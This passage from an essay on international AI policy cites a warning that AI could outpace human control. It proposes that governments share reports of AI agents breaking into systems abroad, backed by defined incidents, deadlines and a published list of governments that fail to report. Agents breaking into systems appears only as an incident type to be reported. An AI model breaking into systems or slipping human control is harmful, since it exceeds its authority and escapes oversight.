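The timetable is another difficulty. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Governments could start with a small commitment to pass on any report of an AI agent breaking into systems in another country. They would need to define precisely what counts as an incident, set a deadline, and publish a yearly list of governments that had failed to set up a reporting system. The Paris committee's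 experience suggests that most governments would want to stay off that list.
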